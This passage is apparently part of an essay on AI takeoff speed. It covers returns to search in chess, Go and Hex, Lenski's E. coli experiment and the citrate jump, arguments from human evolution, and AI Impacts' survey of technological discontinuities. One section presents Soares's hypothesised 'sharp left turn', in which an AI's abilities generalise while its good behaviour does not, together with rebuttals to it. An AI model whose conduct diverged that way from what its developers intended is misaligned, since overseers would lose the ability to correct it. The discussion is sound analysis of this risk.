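Felten had already counted better algorithms among the inputs that grew exponentially, so he and Yudkowsky don't disagree much about what happened. But neither series measures how much improvement a given amount of research produces, which the argument depends on. If a steady number of programmers produced the straight line in Elo, the same amount of research kept producing the same improvement, but if it took exponentially more programmers, the returns were poor. Yudkowsky suggested modelling chess progress as a function of computing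 power and the total time engineers had spent on the algorithms, which would distinguish the two cases.

### How far the conclusion depends on Elo

Elo is a logarithmic scale, and several of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that anyone can convert Elo into a scale he called ExpElo, on which the ratio of two players' ratings, rather than the difference, predicts the result. Predictions are identical on the two scales, but progress is linear on Elo and exponential on ExpElo. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A commenter answered that we can learn from games only who is better than whom, so any number we attach to the ranking is arbitrary.

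In a simple model that Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, credits to Paul Christiano, two players draw random numbers and whoever has the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent wins two thirds of the time, because each number is equally likely to be the highest. A player who draws ten times as many wins 10 games in 11, or about 91%, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo. So blind search gains 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in effort. This is true whether the numbers come from a normal distribution, where the highest of n draws grows slowly with n, or a Pareto distribution, where it grows much faster. A straight line in Elo is therefore compatible with both tiny and enormous improvements in the moves themselves.

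We can redo Felten's calculation on the ratio scale. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that if Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power, then strength on this scale follows a power law. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo, it multiplies strength by about 4, so strength is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.605. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to I^0.605 instead of log(I), it grows roughly like T^2.5, and ten times as much time gives about 340 times as much intelligence. At exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase, growth is exponential. Above 400, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Jones measured about 500 for the board game Hex.

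None of these is a forecast, because we have no reason to think that research speed follows the odds of winning at chess. But Felten's result depends on using Elo, and we have no reason to think that research speed follows Elo either.

Fogelson and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on what we care about. If we care about beating human champions, a cheap smartphone can already do that, and more computing adds almost nothing. If we care about beating other programs, further improvement may still be worthwhile. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much faster a better system improves its successor, which we can't learn from games.

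Felten also had an argument that works on both scales. No player can do better than perfect play, and he cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect chess at a rating of around 3,600. Stockfish was then at around 3,400 and the best programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so he expected progress to flatten within a few years. It does seem to have slowed. In November 2024, Adrien (2024) reported ratings of 3,586 for Stockfish and 3,582 for LC0, a rival program that relies on a neural network. If the ratings are comparable, Stockfish had gained fewer than 30 points a year. But this ceiling is specific to chess, so we can't use it to estimate where the ceiling for designing machines might be.

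### Programs that learn from their own search

The tree grows much faster in Go than in chess. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go positions are also hard to score. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, dealt with both problems by combining search with neural networks. Its program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and learned entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero then applied the same method to other games, including chess.

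The network in these later programs looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both. At each step down the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it and N is how often the search has visited the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and Braun's program uses 1.5. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with Q = 0.10 and P = 0.5 that the search has tried 60 times gets 0.223. A move with Q = 0.05 and P = 0.1 that it has tried only 3 times gets 0.425, so the search looks at that one next. When it reaches a new position, the network's estimate of the winner goes back up the path and updates each Q.

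The network may rate a move highly because it wins a pawn, and the search may then find that the opponent has a dangerous reply. After hundreds of search steps, the search's ratings of the moves are usually better than the network's initial ratings. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's ratings, along with the results of finished games. The next search then starts from better initial ratings and improves on them again.

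This is an example of reinvestment, the fourth step of the argument from search, because the search improves the network that guides it. It didn't lead to an explosion. In Jones's experiments, each network's strength rose from random play during training and then levelled off, following an S-shaped curve. The loop changes what the network has learned, but people still choose the network's size and the training method. Games also suit this loop unusually well, because the rules always determine the correct result and a program can play as many games as the computing budget allows. Braun's program played 3.25 million games in two and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

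Thompson and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at more than 5,100 Elo, compared with 3,800 for the best human player. Much of a trained program's strength can come from searching during play. Braun's network gained almost 1,600 Elo points from 100,000 searches per move. By the Elo formula, the network without search would score about one point in 10,000 games against the same network with that much search.

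### Trading training for search

A program can therefore become stronger through more training or through more search during the game. Jones measured how search can substitute for training, and training for search, in Hex, a game where two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program can play perfectly on boards this small, which gave him a fixed upper limit on playing strength. He played about 700 million games between saved versions of the networks.

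On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search during the game. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position, so in this small game enough training could replace looking ahead almost entirely. Jones was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, because he had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during the game than during training. His later explanation was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

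Whether more training or more search takes less compute overall depends on how much people use the program, because training happens once and search happens on every move. If training takes as much compute as searching for a million moves, then training ten times as much adds the compute of 9 million moves. It also saves 14/15 of the search on each later move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 million moves. For a program that will play only a few games, more search takes less compute.

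### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Jones looked for sudden jumps in playing strength at Hex, which might have meant that a network had found some key insight, but strength rose smoothly with computing power on every board. Perfect play required about seven times as much computing power with each extra row and column, but results on small boards predicted the curves for larger ones well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones notes that Hex has very simple rules and that other games might behave differently.

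AlphaGo's success looked much more sudden. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, and shortly before AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, some Go programmers still expected a long wait. A common reply is that the jump was in spending. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs less than a year later.

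Figures from Thompson and colleagues can be used to estimate how much AlphaGo's hardware contributed. Even without the GPUs, AlphaGo had about 600 times as many processors as a laptop had cores. At 246 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, that adds about 680 points. Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s, so the extra hardware could account for about eight years of progress. This estimate is rough, because computing power explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, and other programs sometimes ran on much better machines than laptops. AlphaGo's learned networks were also new, so spending is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

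We can't measure the jump much more precisely, because the earlier trend is unreliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes a warning that early Go programs seldom entered human tournaments, so they often had no proper rating. The ratings of their human opponents also came from national and online systems that differ considerably.

AI Impacts counts a jump in results as a discontinuity if it is far enough above the trend, even if a jump in spending caused it. But a jump in spending is easier to anticipate than a sudden insight, because somebody has to be willing to spend far more than anyone has before. Such an increase is easier when the leading programs run on cheap machines than when their developers already spend heavily.

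Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997 on a specialised supercomputer, may be a similar case. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that, by the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, the best program on ordinary hardware didn't pass the highest human rating until 2006. Programs had taken about 49 years to get there from beginner level.

The chess record shows one visible jump, which AI Impacts dates to 2007 and puts at a little over five years of progress. A fuller account, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates it to 2008, puts it at four years, and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. At about 50 points a year, four years of progress is roughly 200 points. The association began using faster computers at the same time as Deep Rybka 3 took the lead, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Two other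 rating lists that kept their old hardware also showed large jumps around then, so better software was responsible for part of the jump as well.

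## Biological evolution, in bacteria and in the human line

A chess program will give up a pawn if its search shows that the sacrifice wins a rook three moves later. Natural selection can't make that trade. Random changes in genes, called mutations, make some organisms reproduce faster than others in present conditions, and the genes of the faster ones become more common. The genomes are the candidates and reproduction is the scorer, but nothing in the process looks ahead. (Programmers have borrowed the procedure for evolutionary algorithms.)

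Evolution is also slow. Suppose a mutation raises its carriers' reproduction by a fraction s in a population of size N. By the standard formulas that Yudkowsky gives, the mutation has about a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 organisms, the chance is 6% and spreading takes about 875 generations, or nearly 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Many mutations can spread at once, but only if they don't depend on each other. If mutation B helps only organisms that already have mutation A, B gives little advantage until A is common.

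Some designs are almost out of reach for a search like this. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to store energy. This is because there are few useful stages between no wheel and a working one. A human engineer can instead imagine the finished wheel and work backwards.

### Lenski's experiment

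In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze samples of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so they can later be thawed and grown in competition with their descendants. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates when they share a flask.

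After 50,000 generations, two simple curves fitted the average fitness well. One is a hyperbola, which levels off at a ceiling. The other is a power law,

w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. It slows down but has no ceiling.

| Generations | Fitness by the power law | Fitness by the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
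| 20,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 1.70 |

Lenski and colleagues tested the curves by running more than 1,100 competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The hyperbola predicted that fitness would rise by 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. Fitness actually rose by 5.1%, slightly more than even the power law predicted.

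Fitness nevertheless rises slowly. Under the power law, each doubling of the number of generations eventually raises fitness by only about 7%. Doubling the fitness reached at generation 60,000 would take about 88 million generations, or roughly 36,000 years at the experiment's pace. Lenski and colleagues point to two causes. A useful mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fitter. Lineages with different useful mutations also compete, so many of these mutations disappear because a rival lineage has a better one.

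Averaging smooths out the steps in which fitness rose. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) notes that these steps were visible during about the first 2,000 generations, when single mutations had large effects. Later steps were smaller and harder to see. A single curve may also be too simple. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) discusses a two-phase alternative, in which gains slow sharply around 15,000 to 20,000 generations.

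As with Elo in chess, some conclusions depend on the measure. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the competitions using fitness per daily cycle instead of fitness per generation. The long-term trend stayed the same, but switching measures changed the ranking of the twelve populations at almost every point and changed which one was fittest overall.

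### One population's jump to citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, left over from a 1950 recipe. There are about twelve citrate molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so this food went unused for 31,000 generations, or about 15 years. Then some cells in one population began to use it. By about generation 33,000 their descendants had taken over, and the population had grown several-fold.

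Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the change to a copying error. The bacteria already had a gene, citT, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is off when oxygen is present. The error duplicated 2,933 DNA letters and put the second copy of citT next to a promoter (a switch that turns on the gene beside it) that works in oxygen.

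The ability to use citrate was either an extremely unlikely accident that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations had made it more likely. The frozen samples made it possible to check by replaying evolution from different generations. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 strains of the first 15,000 generations. In all, the replays used 270 strains and produced 17 new citrate-using mutants. These came from 13 strains, all from generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had split into three long-lived branches. In the branch that produced the original citrate users, 8 of 37 tested strains produced them again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had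 made the change more likely.

Later work complicates that account. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) tested a switched-on copy of citT in strains from many points in the population's history. The copy raised fitness by just over 2% in the strain where the change first succeeded and by about 1% in the original ancestor, though the evidence for any benefit in the ancestor was fairly weak. Of 23 other strains, 11 became less fit, five of them by more than 20%.

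So the first step towards citrate may have been slightly useful from the start. But early in the experiment, other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and their carriers would have driven a weak citrate user extinct. Selection then favoured mutations in some later lineages that made the step harmful. The step could succeed only after the competition had slowed and further mutations had removed the harm, so "preparing the way" partly meant undoing an effect of earlier selection.

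Even after the duplication, the jump took time. When Blount and colleagues put a single switched-on copy into a strain, it took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, but in the experiment the next transfer comes within 24 hours. The lineage with the duplication needed about 1,500 more generations, or over seven months, to grow well on citrate. Blount and colleagues found that extra copies of the new arrangement could explain the improvement, while Leon and colleagues emphasise a mutation that switched on a second transport gene. The first mutation raised fitness by only about 2%, but after a few refinements the population was several times larger.

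Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their test of the fitness curves because the standard competitions no longer work for it. The smooth curve and the jump therefore come from different populations in the same experiment, and someone who saw only the curve would have had no warning of the jump.

How rare such jumps are depends on what is being selected for. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other population in the experiment has evolved citrate use in the 20 years since. But in 2016 they and Dustin Van Hofwegen reported getting 46 citrate-using mutants, in as few as 12 to 100 generations, by selecting for citrate use directly. They left the bacteria with citrate long enough that even mutants slow to start using it could benefit. They concluded that the jump was rare because of the design of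 Lenski's experiment. That is a fair point about the waiting time, and it is consistent with the replays, which show that under Lenski's conditions a strain's history affected its chances of evolving citrate use.

### Rugged landscapes

Biologists often picture fitness as height in a landscape, where each location is a genome and neighbouring locations differ by one mutation. Selection pushes a population uphill. If the landscape has one smooth peak, small steps lead to the top. In a rugged landscape, small changes often make things worse, so a local search climbs the nearest hill and gets stuck there, even if a much higher one lies across a valley. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) makes the same point about bacteria, saying that most populations are likely to follow only paths with no harmful step.

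The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied this with a model in which a genome has N genes and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. If K is 0, each gene can improve on its own and there is a single peak. If every gene depends on all the others, changing one gene gives the genome a new random fitness. With 20 genes that each come in two versions, there are about a million genomes, each with 20 neighbours that differ from it by one gene. A genome is a local peak if it is fitter than all 20 neighbours, which happens with probability 1/21, so there are about 50,000 local peaks. Climbs are also short, because each step up halves the number of fitter neighbours on average. A population that starts with ten fitter neighbours will usually be stuck after three or four steps.

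A search stuck at a local optimum can escape by changing many genes at once. Kauffman found that the number of tries needed to find a better variant this way roughly doubles with each success. If the first improvement takes 10 tries, the eleventh takes about 10,000.

This happens because a jump that lands far enough away has a fitness unrelated to that of the starting point. Each try is like drawing another slip from the hat, and better variants become rarer just as record draws do. The doubling doesn't depend on biology, and would apply equally to an engineer who tried unrelated designs at random.

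Real fitness landscapes lie between the single peak and pure chaos. Lenski's bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations, so they hadn't got stuck on a local peak, but each further gain of 7% took about twice as many generations as the last. The citrate-using bacteria show that a valley can open and close as other genes change. Yudkowsky infers that human engineers should meet fewer dead ends than natural selection, because they can cross a valley on purpose, though selection has had a head start of many millions of years.

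### The argument from humans

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago. Where their DNA can be lined up, little more than 1% of the letters differ. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same overall anatomy. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as sticks for catching termites. Some people argue that if so little evolution made so much difference, a modest improvement in an AI system could also make an enormous difference.

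Yudkowsky uses this history to argue against the claim that returns to search are logarithmic. If they were, each equal gain in thinking ability would have taken many times as much selection as the last. But by his dates, *Homo erectus* evolved from the early upright ape *Australopithecus* in about 3.2 million years, and *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* in only 1.8 million years.

Yudkowsky recognises that these dates don't show the two gains were equal. He answers that brain sizes, tools and campfires all seem to have progressed at a steady or slightly rising rate. He adds that if returns fell steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has far better poison than all its rivals. By this argument, chimpanzees should have had time to develop at least a crude language.

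Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains probably became stronger in the human line, since intelligence decides contests between humans more often than it decides contests between scorpions. Far stronger selection could have hidden poor returns, but a mutation with a tiny advantage hardly ever spreads. A change to the brain that raised reproduction by 0.01% would have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of spreading. The benefit of each successful mutation therefore can't have fallen very far. He concludes that returns were roughly constant and that stronger selection may explain the acceleration.

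This argument is weaker than it looks because it draws a conclusion about thinking from a formula about offspring. If people compete mainly with each other, those who are very slightly cleverer than their neighbours might have many more children, just as a slight improvement can decide games between top chess programs. Yudkowsky acknowledges one version of this: if everyone preferred the cleverest available mate, small differences in ability would have large effects on reproduction. The record may rule out a steep decline in reproductive returns, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it was to improve the underlying thinking.

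The human line is also only one example of success. Only an intelligent species can study its own history, so we would find such a success in our past even if nearly every other lineage had stalled.

### Selection for something else

Christiano replies in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that natural selection wasn't selecting for the things humans now excel at. It favours whatever helps an organism reproduce in the near future. For most of human evolution, being slightly better at science or at passing on technology would hardly have helped an ape reproduce. Once conditions changed and these abilities began to help, they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise continuously.

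Someone who has run marathons for years and then takes up cycling may improve at it very fast. A graph of their cycling performance would show a jump, even though their fitness had not changed suddenly. If they had cycled all along, the graph would have risen gradually.

AI Impacts makes a similar argument and adds that selecting for human-like success all along could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. It also questions whether individual humans are so much cleverer than other apes. Much of humans' advantage could come from language and other ways of sharing discoveries, which make a group far more capable than any of its members. In that case, comparing one chimpanzee with all of human civilisation exaggerates the effect of the extra brain tissue.

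*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that the human case is still some evidence for jumps, though weak. Evolution moves in small steps, so if those steps produced a rapid change in intelligence, the landscape of intelligence must have cliffs. A search that aims directly at intelligence would be more likely to find them, because it looks for the steepest way up. The post also expresses doubt that AI developers aim directly at intelligence, since they mostly train systems on narrow substitutes for it. A commenter on the post replies that selection may have begun to favour general intelligence only very late. The rise since then could have been fast but continuous, in which case the human example would provide little evidence about cliffs.

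### Would developers miss the equivalent of culture?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo finds Christiano's reply plausible but asks whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and build on what they know. He also asks whether AI developers would notice the equivalent changes to their own systems.

If simple changes were available, natural selection could have missed them because culture mostly benefits groups. A speaker needs a listener, and a teacher may gain nothing from teaching. Ngo gave this explanation, which supports Christiano, a 45% chance of being the most important one. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture is little use until an animal's other abilities are nearly human, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve before other skills. If either of those matters most, even a breeder who selected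 apes for culture from the beginning might have seen slow progress and then a sudden rise.

Culture could become useful abruptly. Suppose a skill passes from person to person and each learner has a 90% chance of copying it correctly. The skill lasts for 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts for 20 people, and at 99% for 100. Now suppose that everyone who has the skill teaches two others. The skill eventually dies out if learners succeed less than half the time, but it can spread indefinitely if they succeed more often than that. This is the same threshold as a k of 1. A gradual improvement in memory or imitation could therefore take a species from losing almost every discovery to keeping most of them.

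On the second question, Ngo notes that AI researchers have overlooked simple and powerful ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early neural networks. He also doubts that anyone watching chimpanzees would have predicted the huge benefits of culture. If computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea that makes better use of it, the idea could have a much larger effect when somebody finally tries it.

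Ngo gave a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture throughout, and a 30% chance that developers continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. Christiano's reply holds only if both are true, and the chance of that is 15% if they are independent. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because his estimates were rough and the human case is one consideration among many.

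The citrate bacteria illustrate this dispute on a small scale. A simple change gave them access to a large supply of food, and the first step may have been slightly useful even in the ancestor. Under ordinary selection, eleven populations never made the change and one took 31,000 generations. When bacteria were selected for citrate use, the change took at most a hundred generations. This supports Christiano's claim that a sudden gain may reflect what the search selected for. But it also supports Ngo's worry, because the change went unused wherever another improvement helped more in the short run. AI developers who judge each idea by next month's test scores could pass over one whose benefits come later, though unlike bacteria they can decide to give it more time.

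### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher and longtime colleague of Yudkowsky, drew a more alarming lesson from human history. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022) he predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly begin to carry over to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Human brains evolved without physics laboratories or factories, yet they turned out to be able to do physics and engineering. Meanwhile, the drives that had led our ancestors to have many surviving descendants became less effective at doing so, and people invented contraception. Soares expects training to produce a similar split in AI. His claim that general ability arrives abruptly is the part that bears on jumps in capability.

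Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Evolution changes genomes, but a person's knowledge comes mostly from learning during life, which is much faster. A useful gene may need 20,000 years to spread, while a child can learn to make a stone tool in a season. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on a large part of what they learned, the enormous amount of search their brains were already doing was no longer wasted, and progress sped up from the pace of genetic change to the pace of learning.

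In AI training, the main search repeatedly adjusts the network's own connections, and the results stay in the network. A new model can also learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries. Pope therefore sees no comparable waste of learning for AI to eliminate. He doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, but says it would have to come from something else, such as AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data.

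Pope's explanation fits the size and timing of the human jump better than the idea that a small genetic change happened to make brains vastly more powerful. But the contrast with AI is only partial. A language model can work out something new during a long task and lose it when the task ends, unless its developers save the result or train on it. More is lost this way as models discover more for themselves, which is likely as they become more capable.

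Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025). He agrees that human evolution is a poor analogy for building AI, but thinks Soares's claim still contains something important. He says that to create new knowledge without a teacher, a process must generate ideas, select the good ones and accumulate them so that later ideas build on earlier ones. Evolution does this with genes, human societies do it with science and technology, and AlphaZero did it with games. A language model trained on human writing starts with what people have already produced through such a process. For Byrnes, the crucial change would be an AI that can run the whole process by itself in any field, as a society can when it develops mathematics over many generations. We can infer little from Pope's argument about how suddenly such a system would improve,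 because its learning would no longer depend on a supply of human discoveries.

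## Thirty-seven technological trends and the rarity of large jumps

AI developers search more like other engineers than like natural selection, so if engineering often produced large jumps, that would be a good reason to expect one in AI. The history of technology also offers many separate cases to check.

AI Impacts has made the most systematic attempt to check them. Its study *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, all at once.

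### How the study measured jumps

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. Friends and readers sent many of them, some in the hope of a bounty, and others came from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they then looked for something to measure. For example, the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from seeds, might have changed how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, or what it cost to clean a dollar's worth. They chose measures largely by which data they could find. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

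The researchers measured each jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers treated every trend as a straight line or an exponential curve unless it was very clearly something else. If progress stopped for a century and then caught up with the old trend all at once, they did not count it as a jump.

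AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and moderate if it was between 10 and 100 years. It called a jump robust if one of its researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it. Many jumps are not robust because the records are poor. For example, two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but AI Impacts may have lacked data on earlier machines.

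### The ten events

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
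| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

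The group's full count is much higher. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists 88 jumps of at least ten years in 38 trends. (Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.) Of these jumps, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. One event can affect several trends, so the 88 jumps came from only 63 events. Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. The pyramid broke three records for height, the Great Eastern broke two for size, the flight counts once for passengers and once for military payloads, and the other seven events caused one jump each. Five more events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. The remaining 48 caused jumps that were not robust, some of them larger than a century.

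Some of the ten jumps happened because progress on one measure didn't count until another measure had passed a threshold. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If that plane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes kept getting faster while their range grew to the roughly 1,600 miles needed for the crossing, so the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner.

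The ballistic missile was an even clearer case. It flies unpowered for most of its path, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record for military payloads averaged 288 knots, so the first missile to get across was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Anyone who had noticed that rockets were improving faster than planes could have predicted this.

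Other jumps happened on measures that people weren't trying very hard to improve. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the altitude its shells reached was a side effect. The shells carried a small payload and were only accurate enough to hit a city. Across the whole study, 16 measures of product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7.

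Progress also often sped up after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 ceramic, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. She describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

### Nuclear weapons: energy and cost

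The first nuclear weapons were a very large jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. The earlier improvement was two doublings and the jump to nuclear weapons was about eleven, which would have taken well over five thousand years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at about seven thousand years, or more than three thousand with other ways of drawing the earlier trend.

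The cost of that energy did not clearly fall. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. If we include the cost of the Manhattan Project and divide the total among the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests, the figure is $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to release the same energy had cost about $5,600.

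These figures are rough. The $16,800 comes from a story in which a pilot, just before take-off, guessed that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate don't include the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts had no long record of prices, so it couldn't measure a jump in cost in the usual way. Nuclear weapons later became much cheaper. A 2013 US plan works out at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

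AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and can find plenty of small ones. The cost figures fit that suggestion, but energy per dollar was not all that mattered, because nuclear weapons suddenly made it possible for a single plane to destroy a city.

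AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* explains the jump by the timing of the discovery. Inventors often know something is possible long before it is worth the money, and build it once the price has fallen far enough. But a few years before the first bomb, even physicists generally didn't think one was possible. By the time they realised it was, the project was already worth an enormous investment, so there was no chance for the smaller steps that might have come first.

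### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* lists it at 22,990 tons by an old formula for cargo capacity. The researchers had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so they compared it with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. This seems reasonable, because three years earlier the largest ship in the world had been only slightly bigger than the biggest warship. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight.

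But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially. A hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, fits better, and here that date is about 1869. On this curve, tonnage is proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the number of years left until then. If we scale the curve to match the 3,759-ton record of 1852, it gives 3,111 tons for 1839, when the actual record was 3,104. The Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead of this curve by cargo capacity and 13 by weight.

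The smaller numbers don't make the ship any less surprising. The curve goes to infinity by 1869 and reaches 22,990 tons only in the last few weeks before that, so no ship built in 1858 could have been much more than 11 years early, however large it was. Real ships did not follow the curve to infinity. Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous Progress*, compared lengths instead of tonnage and put the Great Eastern about 40 years ahead, which is also roughly how long it took other ships to match its length.

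Brunel had shown that a much larger ship was possible, but not that anyone needed one yet, and the ship lost money. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000 in revenue, when its owners had expected $700,000. It later laid telegraph cables, including the 1866 one in the table.

### Why ten events in 37 trends is not a probability

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose the trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so we can't take 32% as the chance that a new technology will have one. The group calls the figure a loose upper bound for similar trends. It is loose partly because some trends cover short periods and may have had jumps at other times.

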